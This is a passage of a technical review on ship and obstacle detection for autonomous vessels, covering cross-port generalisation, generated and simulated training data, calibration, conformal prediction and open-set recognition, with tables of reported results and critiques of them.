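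Suppose the images contain two ships and a detector reports three boxes, of which only the second most confident is wrong. Precision is 100% up to a recall of 50%, then 67% at full recall, so AP is about 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 67% = 83%. Under AP@0.5, a box is right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. The stricter AP@0.5:0.95 averages AP over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

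AP measures performance across all confidence thresholds, but a ship runs its detector at one. If the confidence scores all drop in new waters but keep the same order, AP doesn't change, even though the detector misses more objects at its old threshold.

Liang and colleagues built a mixed test set, Ship-GEN, from some of the test images in the WUTDet and WaterScenes datasets and all of those in a third, WSODD. They deleted every label except "ship", which removes differences in class lists but not in how boxes were drawn. They then trained eight detectors on each dataset separately. The table gives AP@0.5:0.95 for DEIM-D-FINE-S, which scored highest on WUTDet's own test images, at 71.8%.

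| Training source | Ship-GEN, all ships | Small ships | Large ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| WUTDet | 46.3% | 44.6% | 49.6% |
| WSODD | 31.9% | 5.4% | 51.3% |
| WaterScenes | 25.4% | 10.0% | 45.1% |

Liang and colleagues conclude from this that training on WUTDet helps detectors generalise, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest because all three training sources also supplied test images. WUTDet has an unusually large share of small, distant ships, and its lead comes from small and medium ones. On large ships, all eight detectors did better after training on WSODD's 7,467 images than after training on more than 80,000 from WUTDet. Much of the overall lead may reflect the distant ships off Zhoushan in the test images. Separate scores for each source would have shown whether it does.

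The drop from 71.8% to 46.3% is more informative. Some of the Ship-GEN images come from Zhoushan, where this detector does well, so its score on the others is probably even lower.

Bad weather in the waters where it was trained lowered the same detector's score far less. It scored 71.9% in normal conditions, 70.7% in glare and 65.5% in rain, after training on images of all three. In fog it scored 72.9%. Every detector Liang and colleagues tested did better in fog than in normal conditions, although they write that fog made every detector worse. This may be because annotators can't draw a box around a ship that fog hides completely, which leaves the easier ships in the test.

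The number of images seems to matter less than what they show. WaterScenes has 54,120 images, about seven times as many as WSODD, yet gave the lowest score with all eight detectors. Here too, the make-up of the test set may have affected the scores. A cleaner test of the value of variety would be to take a collection from many places, such as LaRS, train on all but one of them and test on the place left out.

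### Generated images

Filming in more places is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues made new training images from old ones. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. Their model also follows a label mask, which marks each pixel as water, sky or obstacle. The new picture keeps the original's layout, so the original labels still fit.

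With plain prompts such a model tends to produce near-copies. Zhang and colleagues countered this in two ways:

- They wrote a list of descriptions for each class, such as "choppy harbor waves", and combined them at random into prompts.
- They added noise to the encoded prompt during generation and varied how strictly the model had to follow the mask. At each step, a control loop compares two versions of the result and adds more noise if they are too alike.

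They trained three networks on MaSTr1325 with and without the extra images and tested them on MODS. For comparison, they also used ordinary augmentation, which flips, tilts, blurs and brightens the original images.

| Network | Original images only | Ordinary augmentation | Generated, plain prompts | Generated, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 92.2% | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Mask2Former | 85.3% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
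| SAM-Adapter | 94.3% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

These are F1 scores. The paper reports 92.1% for DeepLabV3+ with varied images, but the precision and recall it lists (93.1% and 95.0%) give 94.0%.

On the corrected figure, training on the varied images scored 0.9 to 1.8 points higher than training on the original set. Compared with ordinary augmentation, which takes almost no extra work, it scored 1.3 points higher with one network and 0.8 and 0.1 points lower with the other two. The table gives only one figure for each setting, and differences this small could well change if someone repeated the training. DeepLabV3+'s precision rose, but its recall fell from 97.2% to 95.0%.

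Since MODS probably comes from the same coast as MaSTr1325, the study doesn't show whether generated images help in new waters. The method is best suited to varying light, weather and water texture. Because every generated image follows an existing mask, the method can't produce a harbour with a different layout, and it adds no obstacles where the original image had none.

### Pretraining in a simulator

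A simulator can supply new layouts and vessels with exact labels, because the software stores the position of every hull. In *MMUSV-Sim*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) built one with a commercial game engine. It has three environments (an island, open sea and a port), more than 30 vessel models from about 3 to 300 metres long, and adjustable weather, daylight and waves. The vessels follow set paths with added rolling and pitching, and the simulator doesn't calculate how a hull responds to the water.

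The team used it to generate a dataset of 33,525 lidar sweeps and tested whether these help a detector on real data. They trained the same lidar detector on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data in SeePerSea, a public collection of real recordings made on the water, starting either from random weights or from weights learned in the simulator. The detector draws its boxes on a top-down map, and the team tested it on SeePerSea's own validation images.

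| Share of real training data | AP@0.5, random start | AP@0.5, simulator start | AP@0.7, random start | AP@0.7, simulator start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.41% | 38.10% | 0.07% | 2.36% |
| 20% | 30.73% | 57.27% | 3.46% | 10.42% |
| 50% | 47.74% | 69.14% | 17.35% | 20.32% |
| 100% | 55.13% | 76.60% | 25.46% | 38.12% |

Pretraining helped at every step. With 20% of the real data, the pretrained model did slightly better than the randomly initialised one did with all of it, so pretraining could save a good deal of labelling. It helped less with the exact position of the boxes when real data were scarce, and with 10% of the data, AP@0.7 was still only 2.36%.

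This shows transfer from simulation to real data, but not from one port to another, because the detector was then trained and tested on data from the same real collection. Random weights are also a weak baseline, since pretraining on real lidar data from elsewhere might have helped as much.

For cameras, Li and colleagues made the tougher comparison. They fine-tuned two detectors, one first trained on the simulator and the other on COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs. With 1% of the local training images, the simulator-trained detector had the higher AP@0.5:0.95 on SMD (75.2% against 70.7%) and on MarDCT, a boat dataset linked to Venice (80.3% against 77.3%). The COCO-trained detector scored higher on SeaShips, which comes from port surveillance cameras (46.6% against 32.8%). With all the local images, the two scored within half a point of each other on all three datasets.

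The organisers of the 2023 MaCVi workshop saw notable differences between how well networks found people and boats, which are common in general collections of everyday photographs, and how well they found marine objects such as mooring piers. They suspected that pretraining on those collections caused the differences.

The high scores in the camera test are somewhat suspect. Both detectors reached an AP@0.5 of about 96% with only 1% of the SMD training images. SMD consists of video, and if the split put frames from the same video in both the training and test sets, even a small training sample would include most of the ships in the test. The scores would then be weak evidence of how well the detectors work in waters absent from the training images.

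### Local images, with and without labels

Fine-tuning on local images gave the largest measured gain in the Singapore test. Recall rose from 71.7% to 90.2%, which means the network detected about two thirds of the obstacles it had been missing, but it also raised more false alarms, and precision fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. Annotating 1,000 local images this way takes about 17 hours at one minute per image, compared with about 330 hours for full pixel labels.

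The researchers measured this gain only in Singapore. Fine-tuning can make a network worse at what it learned before, so a fine-tuned network on a vessel that trades between two regions would need to be tested again in both.

Adaptation without labels is even more attractive, because a ship collects unlabelled images on every voyage. The Singapore test included one such method, Fourier domain adaptation (FDA). It replaces the coarse patterns in the labelled training images, such as overall colour and brightness, with those from images of the new waters. It keeps the training images' fine patterns, such as edges, so the old labels still apply.

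On SMD, adding FDA to WaSR lowered recall from 67.0% to 41.5% and the F1 score from 75.8% to 56.2%. Changing colours can't turn a view from a boat into a view from the shore, which would explain why FDA didn't help, but not why F1 fell by about 20 points. The new patterns may have blurred the contrast between small boats and water. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a similar risk, that methods which force two sets of images to look alike can also make objects look more like their background.

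Precision hardly moved, at 86.9%, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would have noticed nothing. Deshmukh and colleagues set a condition that would catch such a failure. In their formulation, an adapted detector must keep

Recall(B) ≥ Recall(A) − ε

where recall is the share of real objects that get a candidate box and ε is a tolerance chosen for the application. Checking the condition takes labelled images from B. Adaptation without labels may save on training labels, but not on test labels.

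Unlabelled images did help when they came from the same collection as the labelled ones. WaSR scored 83.8% on MODS when trained with full labels for only 5% of MaSTr1325, and 90.1% when training also included the other 95% without labels, through a method called ATSO. Unlabelled footage is therefore a plausible way to supplement a small local training set, though this result comes from one coast.

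### Ports that nobody sampled

All these tests compare fixed sets of images, but waters change over time. WUTDet covers only three months, so it can't show how a detector trained in one season performs in another. On the river images of Cvenkel and colleagues, a method tuned in a sunny June found almost nothing in a rainy September, which suggests that a change of season can matter as much as a change of port. A full test would train a detector on images from one part of the year and measure it on images from the rest, using the same place and camera. Later changes, such as a new ferry fleet or a wind farm, call for monitoring in service, which classification societies' documents discuss.

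These tests also leave out new types of craft. Ship-GEN labels only ships, so a detector gets no credit there for finding a log or a swimmer. Liang and colleagues also removed all footage without ships from WUTDet, so their home-water scores don't show how often a detector would raise a false alarm on an empty sea. Tests that add artificial fog, blur or noise to existing images measure the effect of a worse picture when the place, the craft and the camera stay the same.

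No number of images from Singapore can show that a detector works in Rotterdam, because what matters is how many ports it has been tested in. Suppose a detector passes its test in five ports drawn at random. At 95% confidence, it could still fail in up to 45% of all ports, since a detector with that failure rate would pass five times in a row with a probability of 0.55⁵, or about 5%. To bring the limit below 5%, it would have to pass in 59 ports without a failure. The tests above cover a handful of places, which researchers chose because labelled images already existed.

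## Experiments on how well detectors report their own uncertainty

A detector that makes mistakes in an unfamiliar port does less harm if its confidence also drops there, because the ship can then slow down or call for help. This requires calibration, which means that the detector's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. When a calibrated detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 70%, about 70 of them are correct.

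### Why a score of 95% isn't a 95% chance

Many networks turn their raw class scores into percentages with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k, and the sum runs over all the known classes. The percentages always add up to 100 and depend only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose a detector has only two classes, boat and buoy. A clear view of a boat might score 6 for "boat" and 3 for "buoy", which gives "boat" 95%. A log that resembles neither might score −4 and −7, which also gives "boat" 95%. The log's low raw scores are a sign that the object is strange, but the softmax function removes that information.

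Training tends to inflate a detector's confidence scores. Even after the network classifies every training image correctly, raising the score of the right class still lowers the usual training loss. The network can therefore grow more confident without becoming more accurate on new images.

Some detectors score each class separately, so their scores don't have to add up to 100%. Such a detector can give a floating log a low score for every class, but without labelled logs in the training data, nothing ensures that it will.

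To measure calibration, researchers sort the reported boxes into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its precision. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the average gap:

D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |precision_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, and N is the total number of boxes. If 80 of 100 boxes at 90% confidence are correct, and 55 of 100 boxes at 60% confidence are correct, the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points.

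Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, note that researchers usually report D-ECE together with average precision. They need both because D-ECE covers only the boxes a detector reports, so a detector that misses nine boats in ten can still have a D-ECE of zero.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy is to divide all raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the difference of 3 in the example shrinks to 1.5, and the confidence in "boat" falls from 95% to 82%. The most probable class stays the same. Engineers choose T using labelled images they kept out of training.

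Temperature scaling can correct a detector that is too confident on average, but it doesn't help distinguish the log from the boat, because it lowers the confidence for both to 82%. The temperature T is also fitted to the waters where the held-out images were taken. In a port where the detector is less accurate, the same T will probably leave it overconfident.

*Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) instead adds a calibration term to the training loss, so it needs no held-out images. The term improved a transformer-based detector's calibration on both familiar kinds of images and images from other domains. The tests included COCO's everyday photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about ships.

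### Measuring disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to match for objects like those in the training data and may differ for others. Averaging the outputs often improves accuracy too, but five networks take about five times as much computing as one.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times and compare the results. *Forward-Looking Sonar Patch Matching* (2021) applied this method to a network that judges whether two sonar images show the same object. Uncertainty was lowest for the easiest pairs, such as the same object in similar poses. Becktor,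 Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, combined Monte Carlo dropout with outlier detection.

Two standard formulas summarise the answers of M networks or runs. Write pₘ for the class probabilities from run m, and p̄ for their average:

Predictive entropy: H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ

Mutual information: I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Predictive entropy captures total uncertainty, both aleatoric and epistemic. The subtracted term is the average uncertainty within single runs, which represents the aleatoric part. The remainder is mutual information, which measures disagreement between runs and estimates the epistemic part. The table applies both formulas to a detector with two classes, "boat" and "buoy".

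| Probability of "boat" in four runs | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 | A shape half hidden by fog |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 bit | 0.71 bits | An object unlike the training data |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 | A clear boat, or a log that fools every run |

The last row is the dangerous case because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, and neither number then shows that anything is wrong.

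Deciding how much disagreement is too much is also hard. *TULIP* (2023), a network that fills in sparse lidar data, processes each sweep 50 times and removes points whose positions vary too much. The paper sets the threshold at 0.03 for two datasets and 0.0005 for a third, 60 times lower. A threshold that suits one lidar and location may therefore be useless for another.

### Uncertainty about position

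A navigation system needs to know where an object is as well as what it is. Instead of predicting only a distance μ, a network can also predict a variance σ², which describes how far off it expects to be. Engineers train it with a loss such as:

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Here y is the true distance. If the network predicts too small a variance, its errors make the first term large, while too large a variance increases the second term. For objects on which the typical error is 3 metres, the average loss is lowest when the network predicts σ² = 9.

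This variance mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, tested the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on a detector that finds cars in lidar data. Its aleatoric uncertainty depended on the car's distance and on whether something hid part of the car, while its epistemic uncertainty was related to detection accuracy. Modelling aleatoric uncertainty also improved detection by 1% to 5%.

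An ensemble can estimate its total uncertainty by adding the average variance its networks predict to the variance between their answers. If three networks place a boat at 98, 100 and 102 metres, each with σ = 3 metres, the total variance is 9 + 2.7 = 11.7, or a σ of about 3.4 metres. But the predicted variance is itself a network output, so it can also be wrong in new waters.

### U-MPCD, a lidar detector on the Thames

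Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Maritime Point Cloud Detector (U-MPCD) for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, built a boat detector that estimates both kinds of uncertainty. They tested it on lidar recordings made on the Thames in central London, six hours a day for four days, in normal hydrographic survey conditions. The recordings cover about 11.4 km of busy river with many types and sizes of boat.

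The detector groups the lidar points into vertical columns and extracts the fine detail in each, which matters most for small boats. It then processes the columns as a flat map, using a convolutional network and a transformer that relates distant parts of the map. This helps it recognise a long hull as one object. The basic version, MPCD, improved detection accuracy by 12.8% over the baseline.

U-MPCD adds multi-input multi-output (MIMO), which makes one network behave like a small ensemble. During training, the network receives several different scenes at once and has a separate output for each. In use, it receives the same scene several times, and the differences between its outputs indicate epistemic uncertainty. *LiDAR-MIMO* (Pitropov, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adapted this method to lidar by combining the inputs after the network's first processing steps. This version could run twice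 as fast as Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble, with comparable uncertainty estimates.

On the Thames data, the extension raised detection accuracy by a further 2%, and U-MPCD processed 15 lidar sweeps per second. A vessel at ten knots moves about a third of a metre between sweeps, so processing speed is unlikely to limit the detector's use.

The evidence for the detector's uncertainty estimates is much weaker. The abstract gives no calibration error and doesn't compare accuracy between certain and uncertain boxes. *Research*, a page by the group behind the detector, calls its confidence estimates "calibrated" but gives no figure either. The 2% gain doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates are reliable, since averaging several outputs can improve accuracy even if the differences between them are a poor guide to error.

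Calibration on small boats deserves a separate check, because a detector could be well calibrated over all boats but overconfident about the small ones. In *KSG-Net*, Huai, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained eleven other lidar detectors on 7,820 sweeps from the Thames and London's docklands and tested them on another 1,380. These may not be the recordings that Xie and colleagues used. All eleven had a lower average precision for small vessels than for medium ones. The best scored 81% on small vessels and 95% on medium ones, while PointPillars, an older design, scored 47% and 51%.

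Huai and colleagues also used lidar data from the ports of Wuhan, Shanghai and Qingdao. Running U-MPCD on those recordings without retraining would be a useful test of whether its epistemic uncertainty rises wherever accuracy falls, as it should. The port data came from a different type of lidar, so a rise alone wouldn't prove that unfamiliar boats had caused it.

Few maritime studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have measured the calibration of a learned detector on ships, or applied ensembles or conformal prediction to one. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied epistemic uncertainty in the segmentation of underwater debris, a related task with different cameras and surroundings. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, list uncertainty-aware fusion of several sensors as an open challenge. Ship researchers have used these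 methods for purposes other than detection. For example, *Probabilistic Prediction of Ship Maneuvering Motion using Ensemble Learning* (2024) trained an ensemble on port navigation and tested its predictions on zigzags and turns.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any detector's estimates into ranges with a stated chance of containing the true value. It makes no assumption about how the detector works or what its errors look like. For a camera system that estimates the distance to other vessels, it works as follows:

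1. Collect 199 estimates that played no part in training, and measure the true distances, for instance with lidar.
2. Calculate the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% target, take error number (199 + 1) × 0.9 = 180 as the margin, rounding up if the result isn't a whole number.
4. Add and subtract this margin around every new estimate.

If the 180th smallest error is 12 metres and the camera system estimates that a boat is 150 metres away, the range is 138 to 162 metres, and a cautious planner would use 138 metres.

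*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) states the general guarantee:

1 − α ≤ P(true value in range) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Here α is the accepted failure rate and n the number of held-out cases. With α = 0.1 and n = 199, the chance lies between 90% and 90.5%. The upper limit applies only if no two errors are equal.

The guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the sorted list, and in 180 of those places it is no larger than the margin.

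Video easily violates this assumption. If all 199 errors come from one ferry on one afternoon, they contain little information about errors on fishing boats the next day. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026) reduces the problem by keeping each scenario, the counterpart of a voyage, entirely within the training, calibration or test set.

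A change of waters breaks the guarantee more thoroughly. Suppose that 120 of the 199 errors at home were 6 metres or less, and that every error doubles in a new port with different boats and hazier air. The 12-metre margin would then cover only the errors that would have been 6 metres or less at home, about 60% of the total, but the system would still label its range "90%". Restoring the guarantee requires measuring true distances in the new port, where the margin would be 24 metres.

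Even in familiar waters, the 90% is an average over all cases. If four boats in five are close and the margin always covers their errors, the margin could fail for half of the distant boats and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of held-out cases. With one set of 199, the true coverage will usually lie between about 86% and 94%.

Higher targets need more data. For 99%, the margin is the 198th smallest error, so two unusual cases can change it greatly. For 99.9%, the rule would use the 200th smallest error, but there are only 199, and a target that high needs at least 999 held-out cases.

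Guaranteeing the accuracy of a whole bounding box is harder than guaranteeing a single distance. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes methods that set a margin for each coordinate or for each box. If each of a box's four edges has a 90% guarantee, the chance that all four are right could be as low as 60%. Setting each edge's target at 97.5% restores the 90% guarantee for the box. These guarantees don't cover objects the detector misses, such as a log that gets no box.

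### What a ship can do with the number

Slowing down gives the ship time to collect more images and to stop. A vessel covers the 138 metres to the nearest plausible position of the boat in 27 seconds at ten knots and 54 seconds at five. But every 500 metres travelled at five knots instead of ten adds about 97 seconds to the voyage, so 20 false alarms would delay a ferry by over half an hour if each slowed it for that distance. Many ships also steer poorly at low speed.

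Leaving more room for uncertainty is easy in open water but hard in a channel. Suppose the detector reports an obstacle in the middle of a channel 80 metres wide. A vessel 15 metres wide that keeps 20 metres clear of obstacles needs 35 of the 40 metres on one side. If it adds 12 metres for uncertainty, it no longer fits and has to stop for what may be a reflection. A sudden turn to avoid a false detection can also surprise other ships or bring the vessel closer to a real obstacle.

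If a vessel sends 20 alerts an hour and each takes an operator 30 seconds to check, the operator spends ten minutes of every hour on that vessel, so six such vessels take up all of the operator's time. Operators may also start dismissing alerts without looking closely when most of them are false.

Calibrated probabilities would help a designer choose between these responses. Responding is worthwhile when

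p × L > c

where p is the probability that the ship will otherwise hit a real obstacle, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of the response. If a collision costs 1,000 times as much as slowing down, the ship should slow down whenever p exceeds 0.1%. Detectors normally discard boxes with such low confidence. And when p is exactly 0.1%, 999 slowdowns in 1,000 are unnecessary, so an operator may well switch the system off before it prevents a collision.

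Researchers in other fields have put uncertainty estimates into controllers and planners. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set a margin on the estimated gap between an aircraft's fuel probe and the tanker's hose, and includes that margin in the docking controller. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (2025) reports up to about 50% fewer hazardous violations on maps made from satellite data.

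The closest maritime work is a simulation in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026). A two-metre boat crossed a 32-metre square among three to six moving vessels, which it tracked with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines noisy measurements and estimates its own error. For up to three seconds in each run, the researchers increased the variance of the measurement noise a hundredfold and delayed the measurements by two seconds. The filter was still set for normal noise, so it was overconfident, much like a detector in new waters.

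Zhang and colleagues compared the filter's stated error with an estimate of its actual error, and used the difference in two ways. During training, the system gave less weight to moments when the two disagreed. In use, a safety layer widened the range of directions that could lead to a collision:

α = arctan(e⊥ / d′) + arcsin(R / d′), where d′ = d − e∥

The angle α extends to each side of the line to the other vessel, d is the estimated distance, and R is the safety radius. The largest plausible position errors along and across that line are e∥ and e⊥. At 10 metres, with the study's radius of 2.2 metres, α is 12.7° with no error and 20.5° with an error of 1 metre in both directions. The boat may still steer within this angle if it has enough room to brake or turn away.

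The new training method, apparently tested without the safety layer, succeeded in 91.4% of runs, compared with 79.7% for a standard learning method. Collisions fell from 20.2% to 8.5% of runs, and average speed fell from 1.36 to 1.27 metres per second. A method that modelled noise in the training targets but ignored the filter's reliability succeeded in 86.1% of runs, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from the new training method. In one encounter with ten vessels, the boat hit one of them both when it had no safety layer and when it had a simpler one. With the new layer, it passed that vessel at a distance of 2.25 metres.

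The simulated boat received every vessel's position directly, without using a learned detector. It never had to slow down for a reflection or avoid a log that its sensors had missed, so the results don't show how the method would handle either.

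## Experiments on recognising objects outside the trained classes

A ship can slow down when its detector is uncertain, but a detector whose only classes are boat and buoy must still label a log as one of them. Open-set detection adds an "unknown object" label. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) requires the classifier both to name known objects accurately and to pick out unknown ones. A detector that labelled everything unknown would flag every log but would not identify any of the boats around the ship.

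*Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) uses "out-of-distribution" for unusual states of the vessel itself. Its scores of up to 99% come from simulated motion and control data, not images.

### Scores for rejecting an object

Most methods calculate one number for each object and compare it with a threshold. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability, the model's confidence in the most probable class. As *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes it, a high maximum marks the object as known and a low one as unknown.

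This fails on the log from the earlier example. The boat had raw scores of 6 for "boat" and 3 for "buoy", the log had −4 and −7, and both came out as 95% "boat". No threshold on that percentage can separate them. The energy score uses the raw scores directly:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

Here fₖ(x) is the raw score of image x for class k. The largest raw score dominates the sum, so E is roughly that score with its sign reversed. E is −6.05 for the boat and 3.95 for the log, so a threshold of 0 would accept the boat and reject the log. The calculation needs no retraining, because the network already produces the raw scores.

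However, nothing in ordinary training makes a log's raw scores low. The usual loss depends only on the differences between raw scores, so a log could just as well get 6 and 3. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) adds a training step to address this. Becktor and colleagues, who used it on ships, describe how it works:

1. Pass the labelled training images through the network and collect their features, the list of numbers that a late layer produces for each image.
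2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class.
3. Draw samples from the unlikely outer region of each distribution. These are the synthetic outliers. They are only lists of features, with no image behind them.
4. Train the network to give real examples a low E and synthetic outliers a high E, while it continues to learn the classes.

The total loss is L = L_class + β × L_outlier, where β sets how much the second task counts. (Becktor and colleagues write of "high energy" for known objects, which fits −E rather than the formula they print.)

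The main appeal of VOS is that it needs no training images of logs. But its synthetic outliers lie around the known classes in the network's feature space. If the network extracts nearly the same features from a wet log as from a dark hull, the log's features fall among those of boats, so the new boundary doesn't exclude it.

Logit normalisation changes the classification loss instead. "Logits" is another name for the raw scores, and the method divides them by their overall size before applying softmax:

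L = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ / (τ‖f‖)) ]

f_y is the raw score of the correct class, ‖f‖ is the Euclidean length of the score vector, and τ is a fixed temperature. Raw scores of 6 and 3 have a length of 6.7, and dividing by it gives 0.89 and 0.45. Scores of 12 and 6 give the same two numbers. Inflating all the scores, which is one cause of overconfidence, therefore no longer reduces the network's loss.

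### FPR95 can mean two things

Studies usually report how well a score works as FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Known objects are the positive class, so the threshold is set to let 95% of known test objects pass. FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that also pass, so a lower value is better.

Becktor and colleagues found that other papers calculate FPR95 the opposite way. These treat unknown objects as the positive class, set the threshold so that it catches 95% of them, and count the known objects that it wrongly flags. Papers using either definition cite each other without making clear which class is positive, so readers who compare their figures may be comparing different quantities. A third group reports the true negative rate at the same setting, which is 100% minus FPR95.

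An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms needs the first direction, while one who must catch nearly every unknown object needs the second. A further measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

### The classifier for the GreenHopper

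Becktor and colleagues developed their method for the GreenHopper, a Danish ferry designed to cross the Limfjord at Aalborg autonomously. Their earlier detector for ships at sea had only two classes, buoys and ships. The new network gives an object one of seven more precise labels: red buoy, green buoy, "Human / Kayak", commercial vessel, leisure craft, sailboat with the sail up, and sailboat with the sail down.

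The researchers collected 10,989 training images and 3,036 test images for a dataset called SHIPS, drawing on their own recordings, the Singapore Maritime Dataset, online footage of the Limfjord and general image collections. They also ran the methods on CIFAR10, a standard set of 60,000 small images of animals and vehicles. The first three columns of numbers give FPR95, and the last gives AUROC.

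| Method | CIFAR10: unknown accepted | SHIPS: unknown accepted | SHIPS: known flagged | SHIPS: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 51.7% | 54.7% | 48.6% | 87.6% |
| VOS | 24.0% | 32.3% | 44.2% | 90.5% |
| VOS, ten dropout runs | 22.9% | 30.6% | 39.4% | 92.4% |
| Logit normalisation | 14.8% | 87.4% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Logit normalisation, VOS, ten dropout runs | 11.9% | 76.3% | 62.5% | 79.9% |

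The plain network accepts about 55 of 100 unknown inputs as known, and with VOS and ten dropout runs the number falls to about 31. In both cases, the threshold is set to accept 95 of 100 known objects. The 44.2% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative drop from about 55 to about 31.

The method helps much less when an operator needs to catch 95 of 100 unknown inputs. It reduces the number of known objects flagged as unknown only from 49 to 39 per 100, which is still far too many for a busy harbour.

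Most of the gain in the first direction comes from VOS. The ten runs of Monte Carlo dropout lower the share by less than two more percentage points and take about ten times the computation. They help more in the other direction, where they account for about half of the gain. The plain network probably used maximum softmax probability. If so, the step to VOS adds both the energy score and the synthetic outliers, and their effects can't be separated from the table.

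The share of correct alarms depends on how rare unknown objects are. Suppose the ferry meets 1,000 objects and ten of them are unknown. The best setting flags seven of the ten, but also about 50 of the 990 known objects, so only about one alarm in eight is correct.

The 95% is also an average over all seven classes, and Becktor and colleagues give no rates for single classes. Five percent of the 3,036 test images is 152, and the "Human / Kayak" class has only 170. If the flagged images came mostly from that class, the system could reject most people and kayaks as unknown while still accepting 95% of known objects. That may be safer than classifying them as buoys, but the information that someone may need rescue would be lost.

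### House numbers and textures as stand-ins for logs

The unknown inputs in these tests came from six public image collections that earlier studies had also used. One contains textures, another contains photographs of house numbers, and the other four (Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN) contain scenes such as rooms and landscapes. None of the collections was made to represent objects floating in a ship's path.

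The CIFAR10 results, which Becktor and colleagues break down by collection, show how much the choice of unknown images matters. Their full method accepted 0.1% of one LSUN version as known and 7% of the house numbers, but 24% of the textures and 32% of the Places365 scenes. For SHIPS, they publish only the average over the six collections, which is weak evidence of how the method would handle logs when results can vary this much.

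A house number is also an easy case because hardly any detector on a ship would draw a box around one. At sea, a classifier receives only inputs that looked enough like a boat or a buoy to get a box. An upturned dinghy, a raft of weed with a bird on it and a floating oil drum would make a more relevant test, and probably a harder one.

The failure of logit normalisation shows that results don't carry over from standard images either. The method lowered FPR95 from 51.7% to 14.8% on CIFAR10 but raised it from 54.7% to 87.4% on SHIPS, so about 87 of 100 unknown inputs in SHIPS passed as known. Tests on the known classes alone would not have revealed this, because the network still labelled 96.9% of known objects correctly, against 97.6% for the plain network, and according to Becktor and colleagues it remained well calibrated.

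Becktor and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. SHIPS is fairly small and dominated by certain types of vessel, while its buoys and people are few and vary a lot. Commercial vessels outnumber green buoys by more than five to one in the training images. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they call for further work. One could test it by removing images from CIFAR10 until it is as small and uneven as SHIPS, then checking whether logit normalisation fails there too.

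### Tests with real ships as the unknown class

A more direct method leaves one class of vessel out of the training data and then tests whether it is detected as unknown. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, did this with satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They used two of the three classes to train a small classifier on top of each of six networks pretrained on satellite data, then measured how well different scores distinguished the third class.

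Besides softmax confidence and dropout, they tested a distance score:

s(x) = min_c ‖z − μ_c‖

Here z is the list of features for image x, and μ_c is the average of the training features in class c. An object far from every class average counts as unknown. The table gives AUROC for the best of the six networks in each case. A real system would do somewhat worse because it has to choose one network in advance, and the best network differs from case to case.

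| Dataset | Class left out | Softmax confidence | Dropout | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo ship | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% |
| FUSARShip | Fishing vessel | 42.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% |
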